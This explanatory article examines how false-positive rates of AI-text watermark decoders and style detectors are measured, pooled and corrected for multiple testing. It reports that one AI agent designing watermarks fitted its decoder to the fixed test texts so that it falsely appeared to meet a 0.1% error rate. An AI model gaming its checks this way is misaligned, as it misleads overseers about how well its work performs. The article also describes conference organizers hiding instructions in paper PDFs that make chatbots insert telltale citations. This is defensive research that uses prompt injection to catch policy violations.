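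Gloaguen and colleagues propose a guarantee that doesn't depend on testing a particular key. They use it to reject watermarks with unreliable decoders in a system where AI agents design the watermarks. For any fixed population of texts and any nominal rate, the guarantee requires that at most 5% of keys have a false-positive rate above the nominal one. A decoder whose rate is correct on average over keys can meet this requirement by multiplying every p-value by 20. It then flags a text at a nominal rate of 1% only if the original p-value is 0.05% or less, so its average false-positive rate over all keys is at most 0.05%. If more than one key in 20 had a rate above 1%, the average would exceed that limit.

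In their tests, which drew a new set of unmarked texts for each key, the Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text configurations failed the rule and TextSeal's passed. The failures don't necessarily mean that those decoders produce many false accusations, because the rule treats a key with a rate slightly above 1% the same as a key with a rate of 50%. In the invented example above, more than a quarter of keys exceed 1%, although the average is exactly right. A user of Claude's or Gemini's decoder needs to know how far the rate for the company's own key exceeds 1%, and a pass or fail doesn't provide that.

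Multiplying p-values by 20 also makes a decoder miss more marked text. When Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the factor of 20 with the smallest factor that still passed their tests, the decoder for the best design from one set of agents caught 13 to 15 percentage points more of the paraphrased marked texts. The guarantee also applies to only one population of texts at a time. If a company's decoder checks 100 kinds of document, the rule allows the false-positive rate to be too high for five of them on average.

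A test on thousands of texts can still go wrong. An earlier version of their system checked each design on 5,000 human-written web texts, under a single key that the agent could choose. One agent found that exactly four of those texts had p-values below 0.0066, and changed its decoder to report anything below 0.0066 as 0.001 or less. The decoder then appeared to meet a 0.1% false-positive rate, but only because the agent had fitted it to the test.

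Another agent added a style-based classifier to its watermark decoder. The combination passed the check on human texts, then flagged 31% of unmarked chatbot replies at a supposed false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier doesn't use the key, so drawing a new one can't correct its errors. Gloaguen and colleagues now keep their test texts private, include machine-written text among them, and test each design under keys that the agent did not choose.

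## Which unmarked texts belong in the test?

A test sample can be misleading if it omits or has too little of any kind of unmarked text that the decoder will be used on, not just machine writing.

Suppose a decoder flags 0.1% of ordinary prose and 3% of repetitive text, such as contracts and parts lists. If repetitive text makes up a share w of the sample, the pooled false-positive rate is a weighted average:

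pooled rate = (1 − w) × 0.1% + w × 3%

| Repetitive share of the sample | Pooled rate | Share of wrong flags that fall on repetitive text |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.13% | 23% |
| 10% | 0.39% | 77% |
| 50% | 1.55% | 97% |

A developer could lower the pooled rate by adding novels to the sample, but someone who drafts contracts would still face a 3% rate. No single mix suits every user. If four-fifths of a law firm's documents are contracts, its rate is 2.42%. The firm can work that out from separate rates for contracts and novels, but not from a pooled figure of 0.39%.

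### From essays to source code

Human prose is the usual starting point, and even good prose contains repeated phrases. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* cites Mark Antony's funeral speech in *Julius Caesar*, which repeats phrases of seven and nine tokens. A decoder can handle such repetition by counting each sequence once.

Legal and technical boilerplate is harder because it also repeats between documents. If 500 tenants submit the same lease, a tester could count it once or 500 times. Counting it once shows how many different texts the decoder gets wrong, while counting every copy shows how many people receive a wrong result. Under a single key, the decoder gives all 500 copies the same result, so the two figures can differ widely and a tester should report both.

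Code and mathematics are more repetitive than most writing, and watermarking sometimes leaves code unchanged. Nemecek and colleagues generated pairs of code samples from the same random seed, one with the watermark on and one with it off. Between 25% and 31% of the pairs were identical, character for character. If a decoder flags such a file, the tester has to record a detection for one copy and a false positive for the other, although no decoder could tell them apart. Nemecek and colleagues also set their threshold on pooled unmarked outputs, which fixes the false-positive rate at 1% for the pool but not for each kind of text in it.

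Other languages need their own samples. Wang and Li, for example, measured high false-positive rates on Chinese text before they removed repeats. Language can also affect the detection rate. Li Xiang, the first author of the textGrain paper, told 樊 (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* that developers can't simply reuse settings tuned on English for Chinese, because the vocabulary and statistics of the two languages differ too much. Those settings control how strongly the system marks its text. A school in Shanghai would therefore need both the false-positive rate and the detection rate measured on Chinese text rather than English.

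### Human and machine text

A decoder will also process a lot of text from AI systems that don't use its key. Keleş, Gürbüz and Kutlu (2023), in *I Know You Did Not Write That!*, found that such text produced more false positives than human writing did.

Their own watermark draws five candidate tokens from the model at each step. It gives each candidate a random-looking number, computed from that token and the one before it, and keeps the candidate with the highest number. The decoder averages these numbers over the text. They tested this watermark and the green-list method on 200-token passages, half based on news-like web pages and half on Wikipedia articles. For each of three small language models, they scored 1,000 human texts and 1,000 texts that the model had written without a watermark. These are the numbers of false positives at z = 4:

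| Model | Human text, their watermark | Machine text, their watermark | Human text, green list | Machine text, green list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OPT-1.3B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| BTLM-3B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama2-7B | 0 | 25 | 2 | 22 |

Almost all of the difference between the false-positive rates for unmarked machine text and human text comes from Llama2-7B. The decoders flagged BTLM's unmarked text no more often than human text, which counts against Keleş and colleagues' explanation that unmarked machine text "inherently resembles" marked machine text.

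Resemblance to marked text is also an odd explanation for these false positives, because this type of decoder doesn't judge style. An unmarked model has no access to the numbers the decoder uses to score tokens, so it can't favor tokens that score well. If its text did resemble marked text in a way the decoder could measure, its average score should be higher than that of human text. On the Wikipedia prompts, Llama2's unmarked text had a lower average z than human text under Keleş and colleagues' watermark (0.17 against 0.28), yet the decoder flagged 18 of the 500 machine texts and none of the human ones.

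If the scores followed a bell curve with the standard deviation of 1 that the theory assumes, their average would have to be about 2.2 for 3.6% of texts to score above 4. The average was close to zero, so the scores must have been much more spread out. On a bell curve, their standard deviation would have to be about 2.1.

Repetition produces exactly this effect. It leaves the average over keys at zero but widens the spread, and the score that Keleş and colleagues describe counts every token, repeats included. They also measured how varied each model's writing was, on a scale where a higher figure means fewer repeated phrases:

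| Unmarked text | Diversity | Flagged, their watermark | Flagged, green list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama2-7B, Wikipedia | 6.10 | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama2-7B, web pages | 6.17 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| OPT-1.3B, Wikipedia | 7.16 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| BTLM-3B, Wikipedia | 7.55 | 0% | 0.2% |
| OPT-1.3B, web pages | 7.87 | 0% | 0% |
| BTLM-3B, web pages | 7.87 | 0% | 0.2% |

The decoders flagged less varied text more often, with trivial exceptions at the bottom of the table. Six rows from three models are not much evidence, and the first two rows have nearly the same diversity but quite different flag rates. A few passages in which the model repeated itself in a loop could explain that difference, since they would produce extreme scores but barely change the average diversity.

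Resemblance could matter because, under a fixed key, common word pairs push the scores of all texts that use them in the same direction. The human web texts in the BTLM test had an average green-list score of −0.46, about ten standard errors below zero if the scores had the expected spread. BTLM's own text averaged −0.42. So the model's text did resemble human text, and the key shifted both by about the same amount. This doesn't explain why one model's output has so many more false positives.

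Repetition is the much better explanation, but the published figures don't prove it. To test it, someone would have to rescore the same texts with each word pair counted once, and under several keys. Newer tests don't settle the question either, because they tend to use one kind of text. Sander and colleagues took their million passages from Wikipedia, and Nemecek and colleagues used model output. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) reports false-positive rates of 0.90% and 1.20% on human text, using thresholds set on other human text for a 1% target. These results are good, but they don't show how the decoders would behave on a chatbot's bulleted lists. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) has a better design, which compares marked text separately with human text and with unmarked machine text.

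The gap may well be smaller for current models, which get stuck in loops less often than small models from 2023 did, and for decoders that remove repeats. Testers should still include several unmarked AI systems and report each separately, since pooling the three models here would have hidden that one of them produced nearly all the false positives.

If the test includes text from other models, testers should also check what those models were trained on. Sander and colleagues report that a model trained on text with their watermark can retain a detectable trace of it. If a company trains a new model on Claude's watermarked output, Claude's decoder might flag the new model's text more often than chance would predict. A tester who labels that text unmarked would count those flags as false positives, even though the decoder detected a real trace of the watermark.

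Text marked with someone else's key also needs its own row. Such text is becoming more common, and Mistral announced a keyed watermark on December 2, 2026, in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. If two companies choose their keys independently, one company's mark should look like ordinary randomness to the other's decoder. But a watermark can make text more repetitive, which could raise the false-positive rate of any decoder that doesn't correct for repeats. In Keleş and colleagues' test, the green-list watermark lowered the diversity of Llama2's Wikipedia passages from 6.10 to 5.38.

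### Human text with marked words in it

In the cases so far, the tester knows which texts are unmarked, even if the decoder misclassifies some of them. But if a person writes an essay and asks the marked model to tidy it, testers could disagree about whether the result counts as unmarked.

According to *A flag is not a verdict*, a training page for office workers, Anthropic's documentation describes a marked text as one that "may have been processed by" Claude. By that definition, it is correct to flag an essay that a person wrote and Claude only tidied. The page's editor strongly objects to a feature that marks people's own work and so implies that the model wrote it. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports a similar concern at OpenAI, which feared that its detector could unfairly target non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their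 writing.

The choice of label can change the published rates considerably. Suppose a decoder flags 10 of 1,000 texts written without AI, 800 of 1,000 texts written by the marked model, and 60 of 200 human essays that the model lightly edited.

| How the tester labels the edited essays | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unmarked, because a person wrote them | 5.8% | 80% |
| Marked, because the model chose some of the words | 1.0% | 72% |
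| Left out | 1.0% | 80% |

Leaving out the edited essays gives the best figure in both columns, so developers have little reason to include them. None of the three labels is dishonest on its own, and the right one depends on the rule the user wants to enforce. A regulator checking whether a company marks its output needs the second row of the table, while a teacher enforcing a rule against AI authorship needs the first. Both can use the result if the tester reports the edited essays as a separate group, with an estimate of how many words the model chose.

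The same choice arises for style-based tools. *Assessing LLM Text Detection in Educational Contexts* (Gehring and Paaßen, 2025) varies the size of the human contribution in its benchmark, among other factors. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, sets a threshold instead. A company vice-president told Times Higher Education, in *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, that the tool doesn't report AI writing below 20% and that the company tests to keep false positives under 1%. A student's essay with one paragraph in ten rewritten by a chatbot would probably fall below the 20% threshold.

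A simpler case of the problem is an article in which a journalist quotes a 200-token chatbot answer in full to criticize it. The hypothetical decoder from the earlier illustration, which catches 80% of fully marked 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive rate, would flag the article about 47% of the time if the whole piece ran to 400 tokens, 23% at 800 and 11% at 1,600. The article does contain the mark, but the journalist wrote everything outside the quotation. The simplest remedy is to remove quotations before scoring, and a tester can include such articles both with and without their quotations.

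### Non-native writers and style-based detectors

A 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford is the best-known evidence that style-based detectors flag non-native writers more often. They ran seven detectors on essays non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English test, and on essays by American eighth-graders. According to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023), the detectors flagged the non-native speakers' essays 61% of the time and unanimously flagged about 20% of them. The detectors almost never flagged the native speakers' essays.

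Those two groups differ in age, topic and much else besides language. But *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study, describes how Liang and colleagues also changed the essays' vocabulary. When they had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When the vocabulary of the American essays was simplified, the detectors flagged more. This is good evidence that these detectors treated predictable vocabulary as a sign of AI. They were also more likely to pass a TOEFL essay after an AI had edited it.

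Turnitin replied that its tool showed a significant gap only for texts under its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Later studies of longer texts suggest that the choice of detector matters at least as much.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the three works. Each had a version that a native speaker had edited, so the author and content stayed the same. For the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, some of the 13 detectors had these false-positive rates:

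| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |

The highest rates mostly reflect the cutoff. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting the cutoff for each tool. A detector that flags every manuscript at that cutoff might still rank texts fairly well. The changes after editing are more informative, because editing made MAGE less likely to flag a manuscript and Fast-DetectGPT more likely. The sizes of these changes are less certain, since another table in the paper lists MAGE's fall for the same period as 13 percentage points instead of 9.

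Park and colleagues show that non-native academic writing needn't cause many false positives, since Binoculars flagged almost none of about 105,000 manuscripts. They had no native writers for comparison, so they can't say how large the gap between the groups is.

*A flag is not a verdict*, a 2026 study by Van Vlasselaer, Van Droogenbroeck and Spruyt, is smaller but tests four tools that universities buy: Turnitin, GPTZero, Copyleaks and Pangram. It used 160 long papers, including 40 theses that non-native graduate students wrote before 2019. It reports that three of the four tools had no false positives and concludes that the fairness problem "did not reappear".

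That conclusion is too strong for 40 papers. By the 3/n rule, finding no false positives in 40 papers is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.5%, though not with anything like 61% for theses of this kind. The count also depends on how a false positive is defined. GPTZero, the fourth tool, estimated that each human thesis was between 1% and 5% AI-written, which few universities would act on. Turnitin marked three of the 40 "uncertain" instead of scoring them, and the researchers treated those as missing.

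The same study shows why a false-positive rate should be reported with a detection rate. Of another 40 papers written entirely by an AI research tool, Turnitin scored 21 at 0% and marked the other 19 uncertain. GPTZero never put the AI share above 27%, and Copyleaks never above 39%. These three tools flagged almost no human theses, but they also largely failed to recognize the AI papers. Pangram's result is more impressive, because it scored the AI papers 86% on average and every human thesis 0%.

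Universities have to decide whether to use AI detection, and the evidence is mixed. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* notes that Waterloo and Curtin have stopped using Turnitin's AI detection, and calls the case for British universities to follow "overwhelming". The 2023 figures aren't enough to support that conclusion about current tools, but a university could reasonably want evidence from more than 40 theses before trusting them.

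### Reporting by group

Developers of style-based detectors should report false-positive rates by the writer's language background and by genre. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites research that found literature reviews especially prone to false positives, and other work that found rates of up to 8% for some types of medical journal. Autistic writers are another group to measure, since the evidence about them has been largely anecdotal.

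For a watermark decoder, the natural way to group texts is by language, genre, length and source. The writer's language background shouldn't matter if the decoder works as designed, but it is still worth checking. Park and colleagues list greater repetition as a common feature of non-native writing, so a decoder that fails to correct for repeats could flag these writers more often even though it doesn't measure style.

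Reporting a rate for each group takes many more texts. A developer who wants to support a 1% rate for each of seven kinds needs at least 300 independent texts of each kind, with no flags among them. Several texts by one person may not count as independent. Epoch AI took five passages from each of its 99 human authors and acknowledges that the passages are not fully independent. Each genre has 165 passages from 33 authors. With no flags, the upper limit on a genre's false-positive rate is 1.8% if the passages are independent, but about 9% if all five passages by an author always get the same result.

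When a test covers many groups, one can look bad by luck. If a detector's true false-positive rate is 1% in each of 20 groups and the tester uses 500 texts per group, there is nearly an even chance that at least one group will have a measured rate of 2% or more. The tester should collect new texts of the same kind and measure the rate again before announcing that the detector is biased against that group or quietly dropping the group from the results.

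## What happens when millions of texts, passages or keys are checked?

In August 2024, two years before it announced textGrain, OpenAI updated *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The update followed a Wall Street Journal report on its unreleased detector, according to The Decoder. OpenAI wrote that text watermarking has a low false-positive rate but would still produce "a large number of total false positives" over large volumes of text, and gave this as one reason for caution. It saw more promise in cryptographically signed metadata, which it said has no false positives. However, such metadata usually disappears when someone copies the words out of the file.

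If a detector with false-positive rate f checks N unmarked texts, the expected number of false flags is Nf. For a million texts, that is 10,000 at a rate of 1% and 100 at a rate of 0.01%. The chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − f)^N

A student who submits 100 unmarked texts over a degree has about a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the false-positive rate per text is 1%, and about a 1% chance if it is 0.01%.

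### When errors cluster

Both of the student's figures depend on the assumptions that the detector's errors are independent and that every text is equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The expected number of false flags doesn't depend on either, as long as f is the average false-positive rate for the texts checked.

Suppose 1,000 students submit 100 unmarked texts each and the detector flags 1% of them, or 1,000 texts. If the errors are independent, about 634 students get at least one false flag, and only about three get five or more. If the errors are all on texts by the same ten students, only 1% of students get a false flag instead of about 63%, but those ten have all 100 of their texts flagged.

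A known risk of style-based detection is that false positives cluster on the same writer. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that a feature can be rare across all reviewers but appear in everything one reviewer writes. A watermark decoder with a fixed key can also repeat its errors, for example when a chemistry student pastes the same safety paragraph into every lab report. A teacher who sees two flags on the same student should check for shared text before treating them as independent evidence.

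### Limits for a large batch of texts

An organization that wants at most a 5% chance of any false flag in a million texts can divide 5% by a million and flag only texts with a p-value of 5 in 100 million or less. This method, the Bonferroni correction, limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false flag. It works no matter how the errors cluster, because that chance can't exceed the expected number of false flags.

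The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead allows some false flags but limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong, averaged over many batches. The share in any one batch can exceed the limit. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for a set of m documents. The tester ranks their p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest rank r whose p-value is at most rq/m, where q is the chosen limit. The tester then flags the r documents with the lowest p-values.

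Suppose a teacher tests ten essays with a limit of 5%. The four lowest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.017 and 0.019, and the rest are above 0.05. The cutoffs for the first four ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. The fourth p-value is below its cutoff, so the procedure flags all four essays, even though the third p-value is above its cutoff. The Bonferroni correction would flag only the first essay.

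Suppose 1,000 texts in a batch of a million are marked and the decoder catches 800 of them. A false discovery share of 5% then allows about 42 false flags, since 42 is 5% of the 842 total flags. That corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 4 in 100,000. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the 800 correct flags would come with 9,990 false ones.

The procedure doesn't need an estimate of the base rate. A batch with more marked texts has more very low p-values, which makes the cutoff looser. The table assumes that the decoder detects 80% of marked texts in each case.

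| Marked texts in a million | Correct flags | False flags allowed at 5% | False-positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 8 | 0.4 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 1,000 | 800 | 42 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 4,211 | 1 in 214 |

Even the middle row requires p-values that are accurate below one in 10,000. That is about the lowest rate that Sander and colleagues could confirm by checking a million passages.

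The detection rate also depends on the cutoff. The next table uses the earlier bell-curve illustration, in which the decoder detects 80% of marked 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive rate. As before, 1,000 of the million texts are marked.

| Length of each text | Caught with a 5% chance of any false flag | Caught with a 5% false discovery share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 200 tokens | 1.5% | 11% |
| 400 tokens | 20% | 70% |
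| 800 tokens | 84% | 99% |

So the looser limit catches far more marked text, especially at 400 tokens. But the 5%, like a predictive value, is an average over all the flags. In the 400-token case, a text exactly at the cutoff has about a 31% chance of being unmarked.

The number of false flags the limit allows also depends on which texts are in the batch. If a university added 10,000 obvious chatbot outputs to a batch of student essays, the 5% limit would allow about 526 more false flags, most of them on the students' work. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* prevents this manipulation by applying the procedure to a complete set of documents that the tester specifies in advance.

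The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent p-values and certain forms of positive dependence, but not every kind of clustering. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called e-BH that allows any dependence. It replaces p-values with e-values, which are nonnegative scores that average at most 1 on unmarked text. A likelihood ratio is one example. For K texts and a limit of q, e-BH finds the largest k for which the kth-highest e-value is at least K/(qk), then flags the k texts with the highest e-values. To flag 842 texts in a million at a 5% limit, each would need an e-value of at least about 24,000. The text at the cutoff in the 400-token example had a likelihood ratio of only about 2,300, so protection against any dependence means missing more marked text.

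Lin and colleagues tested e-BH on pools of 1,000 texts, 200 of which carried a Gumbel-max watermark, with the false discovery rate limited to 10%. Using the evidence gathered so far to choose which text to read further found more of the watermarked texts than choosing at random, for the same amount of reading. With one text in five watermarked, the test was much easier than looking for one in a thousand.

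The better limit depends on what happens after a flag. A publisher choosing which of a million articles to examine more closely can accept 42 false flags. A university that punishes students because of a flag has much less reason to accept them, because 800 correct flags don't help the 42 students it wrongly accuses. It would do better to limit the chance of any false flag, or to treat flags only as a reason to look for other evidence.

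### Searching for marked passages inside a document

A single document can also involve many tests. When a long human-written report contains a few marked paragraphs, a test of the whole document may miss them, so a decoder may test individual passages. Each passage tested is another chance for a false flag. A 12,000-token document has about 72 million possible passages if they can start and end at any token.

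Sander and colleagues restrict TextSeal's search to windows of 64, 128, 256 tokens and so on, moving each window by half its length. This leaves 734 windows in a 12,000-token document. Any marked passage of at least 50 tokens, the default minimum, still has at least half of its length inside one of them. But an unmarked document of this length would have, on average, about seven windows with a p-value below 0.01, and any one of them would get it flagged if the decoder applied that threshold to each window. False positives tend to occur together in overlapping windows, so some documents would have none and others many more than seven.

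TextSeal tests the whole document, the best single window and a combination of up to five windows, then reports the most significant result. It applies a Bonferroni correction for this search, multiplying every p-value by three because there are three methods, and the best window's p-value by a further 734, the number of windows. A window with a p-value of one in a million therefore gives the document a p-value of about 0.002. The correction has to count every window, including those the software discarded after a quick first ranking.

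The penalty for combining windows is much larger, because three windows can be chosen from 734 in about 66 million ways. TextSeal multiplies their combined p-value by that number, by five for the choice of how many windows to combine, and by the usual three, for a total factor of nearly a billion. The combined p-value must therefore be about one in 100 billion for the document's p-value to fall to 0.01.

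The search can still help despite the penalty. When Sander and colleagues placed 400 marked tokens inside Wikipedia text, the search gave a typical p-value below one in 10,000 even in a 12,000-token document, three times the length at which the whole-document test stopped working. They also split the 400 tokens into pieces within an 8,000-token document. The search worked for up to three pieces but did much worse with five, because the signal in each 80-token piece was too weak to overcome the penalty. Their generation settings strengthened the watermark, so text generated with ordinary settings would probably need longer marked passages.

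The corrected p-value applies only to the claim that the document contains the mark somewhere. After TextSeal flags a document, it drops the penalties and uses a moving average to highlight individual sentences. An editor who confronts a writer about one highlighted sentence is therefore relying on a highlight that TextSeal did not test at the stated error rate.

In *FissionGuard*, Wei, Bao and colleagues (2026) try to provide a guarantee for the reported passages themselves. This is hard because a passage chosen for its high score will also do well in a test that uses the same score. In their simplest example, software reads unmarked text until it finds a token with a p-value below some level, such as 0.05. The chosen token is then always "significant" at that level, even though the text is unmarked.

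Their solution splits the evidence from each token in two. The software converts the token's p-value into a standard normal score x and draws a random number v from the same distribution. It uses (x − v)/√2 to choose a passage and (x + v)/√2 to test it. In unmarked text, the two numbers are independent, so choosing a passage by the first doesn't bias the test on the second. A further procedure then limits the share of reported passages that are false discoveries.

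In simulations with a limit of 10%, between 3.5% and 4.4% of the passages that FissionGuard reported contained no mark. For a method that reported every passage its search picked out, the figure was 17% to 22%. Wei and colleagues also tested FissionGuard on model-generated text, where it found between 93% and 98% of the marked tokens. But they set the models to write far more randomly than chatbots normally do, which makes a watermark easier to find.

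Testing a text repeatedly as it grows causes a similar problem. If a writing tool checks an essay after every new word and flags it as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, an unmarked essay has hundreds of chances to be wrongly flagged. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) found that ordinary detectors used this way had error rates well above the intended 5%, while methods designed for continuous checking stayed below it. These methods keep a running e-value, which has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 on unmarked text, however often the text is checked.

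### Many keys and many users

A company can make its watermark identify the account that generated a text, as well as the model, by giving each user a separate key. The decoder then scores a text against every key and reports the best match if its score is high enough. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, show that this makes false positives more common as the number of users grows.

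If an unmarked text is checked against K keys, each with a false-positive rate of f, the chance that it matches at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^K, assuming the matches are independent. Independence is a more reasonable assumption here than for 100 essays by one student, because separate keys give the same text separate random scores. If each user has a key and the false-positive rate is one in a million per key, the chance of a false match is 0.1% with 1,000 users and 63% with a million. Similarly, a school that runs five companies' decoders on every essay, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would get at least one flag on about 5% of unmarked essays.

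Fu and Russell prove an upper bound for the Gumbel-max watermark. If T is the number of tokens and τ is the threshold for the average score per token, the chance of a false match is at most

1 − (1 − exp(T(1 − 0.632τ)))^K

The paper describes the bound as growing exponentially with the number of keys, K, but the formula grows at most in proportion to K. The bound is also too loose for setting a threshold. At 200 tokens, it gives a usable figure only if τ is above 1.58, where the exact Gamma distribution puts the false-positive rate for each key below 2 in 100 billion. A developer should use the Gamma distribution and correct for the number of keys.

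Their alternative is a dual watermark. Each token carries either a detection mark shared by all users or one specific to the user, depending on the preceding words. The decoder uses only the shared mark to decide whether a text is watermarked, so it runs one test regardless of the number of users. Their bound for this test doesn't contain K.

The drawback of a dual watermark is that each mark gets only some of the tokens. In the 200-token bell-curve illustration, with the overall false-positive rate held at 1%, a dual watermark that splits the tokens equally would catch about 47% of marked passages. At the same overall rate, a decoder that tests every user's key on all 200 tokens, with a Bonferroni correction, would catch 53% with ten users but only 14% with 1,000. The dual watermark is therefore better for short texts unless there are very few users.

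Fu and Russell tested the methods on a mixture of marked and unmarked texts from a 7-billion-parameter model. The ordinary method's false-positive rate rose from 18% to 30% as the number of keys increased from 20 to 2,000. A version of the dual watermark that also requires a good match to some user had a false-positive rate between 10% and 17%, with no upward trend. These rates are far too high for practical use, partly because they tuned the thresholds on sample texts instead of setting them to achieve a fixed, low false-positive rate.

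The dual watermark doesn't prevent texts from being matched to the wrong user. In the same test, its accuracy in distinguishing marked from unmarked text stayed near 90%, but the share of texts it also matched to the right user fell from 79% with 20 keys to 69% with 2,000. A company that suspends accounts on this evidence needs a separate error rate for identifying the user, since a text can carry the company's mark and still be matched to the wrong customer.

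### Protecting every reviewer at a conference

In academic peer review, it makes sense to limit the chance of making even one false accusation, and organizers have done so. To catch reviewers who give a paper to a chatbot and submit its answer as their own review, Rao and colleagues hide an instruction in the paper's PDF for the chatbot to include a particular phrase. The most successful phrase was an invented citation at the start of the review, such as "Following Baker et al. (2008)". They drew the citation at random from 9,999 surnames and 11 years, which gives 109,989 possibilities.

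The organizers choose the phrase, so the error calculation doesn't depend on assumptions about how people write. A review can begin with at most one of these citations, so a reviewer who hasn't seen the hidden text has at most a 1 in 109,989 chance of beginning with the right one.

With a Bonferroni correction, the test could never flag anyone here. To limit the chance of any false accusation to 5% across 10,022 reviews, it could flag only p-values of about 5 in a million or lower, but even a perfect match has a p-value of 9 in a million. The Holm correction, which relaxes Bonferroni's cutoff after each flag, fails too because it starts from the same cutoff.

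Rao and colleagues avoid this by first counting how often any of the possible phrases appears in the reviews, without looking at which phrase belongs to which paper. Each appearance adds a 1 in 109,989 chance that a human review contains its own paper's phrase. If there are at most 1,099 appearances, the total is below 1%, and the organizers can flag every match. If there are more, the software drops some phrases or reviews from the test until the total is low enough. This works better than Bonferroni because most human reviews contain none of the phrases and so add nothing to the total.

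The method was tested on 10,022 reviews from the ICLR conference in 2021 and 28,028 from 2024, with 100 AI reviews containing planted citations added to each set. With the chance of any false accusation limited to 1%, the test caught all 100 and flagged none of the real reviews. With a limit of 0.1%, it caught 92. A sound test would usually produce no false flags in one trial like this, so their absence adds little to the mathematical guarantee. The detection results are more informative because they show that the test can still catch most of the AI reviews under such a strict limit.

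The choice of phrase matters greatly. Rao and colleagues also tried 1,000 rare technical terms, but the average human review contained between four and five of them. Even with a 5% limit, the software had to discard so many reviews and terms that it caught at most 4% of the planted reviews.

The International Conference on Machine Learning used a version of this method in 2026, when Nihar Shah, one of the method's inventors, was its scientific integrity chair. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers hid two phrases in each paper, drawn from a dictionary of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion possible pairs. The organizers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models at all.

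The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, or about 1% of all reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers connected to 398 of those reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one false flag among the reviews covered by the ban at 0.0001. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% would have allowed about 40 of the 795 flags to be wrong, which would be hard to defend when one flag could lead the conference to reject a group's paper.

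That probability covers only accidental matches. A reviewer who discovered the hidden instruction and quoted it in a complaint would also match, so a person read every flagged review to rule this out. The probability also doesn't measure how many cases were missed. Most of the models the organizers tried followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer who knew about it could easily remove the phrases, and the method was public for almost the whole review period.

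Adding a second phrase made an accidental match far less likely without requiring a longer review. An ordinary watermark decoder can't tighten its threshold as easily.

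## Can the base rate be known?

A school needs to know its base rate to work out how many of its flags are right, and usually it doesn't. It can't simply count the marked essays, because it needs the decoder to identify them. Critics of predictive values can therefore say that any predictive value rests on a guess. The usual reply is that the school can estimate the base rate from the number of flags, using a formula from medicine.

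### Estimating the base rate from the flags

Let q be the share of all checked texts that the detector flags. Some of these flags fall on marked texts and the rest on unmarked ones. With π for the base rate, t for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, as before,

q = πt + (1−π)f

and solving for the base rate gives

π = (q − f) / (t − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimate in 1978 for disease screening, where doctors know how many people test positive but not how many are ill. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the estimate fails if t equals f, because a test that flags sick and healthy people at the same rate gives no information about how many are sick.

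Suppose a decoder with a detection rate of 80% flags 1.5% of a large collection.

| False-positive rate | Estimated base rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.7% | 1.0% | 54% |
| 1% | 0.63% | 34% |
| 1.4% | 0.13% | 7% |

All three false-positive rates are plausible for a detector with a nominal rate of 1%, since they lie well inside the range of 0.4% to 2.6% that Ozaman gave for a threshold set on 391 passages. Yet the estimated base rate changes eightfold between the top and bottom rows, and a false-positive rate above 1.5% would make it negative. When marked text is rare, the estimate depends mostly on the value used for f.

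Checking more of the collection doesn't help much, because with a million texts, chance moves q by only about 0.02 percentage points. The uncertainty is in f. Measuring a rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 unmarked texts, which also have to resemble the collection. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* states more generally that the method needs unbiased accuracy figures for the application at hand.

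The detection rate matters less for judging flags than for estimating the base rate. If the decoder caught 40% of marked texts instead of 80%, the estimated base rate in the middle row would double to 1.3%, but 34% of the flags would still be correct. Whatever the detection rate, the false discovery share cannot exceed f/q, which is two-thirds in that row.

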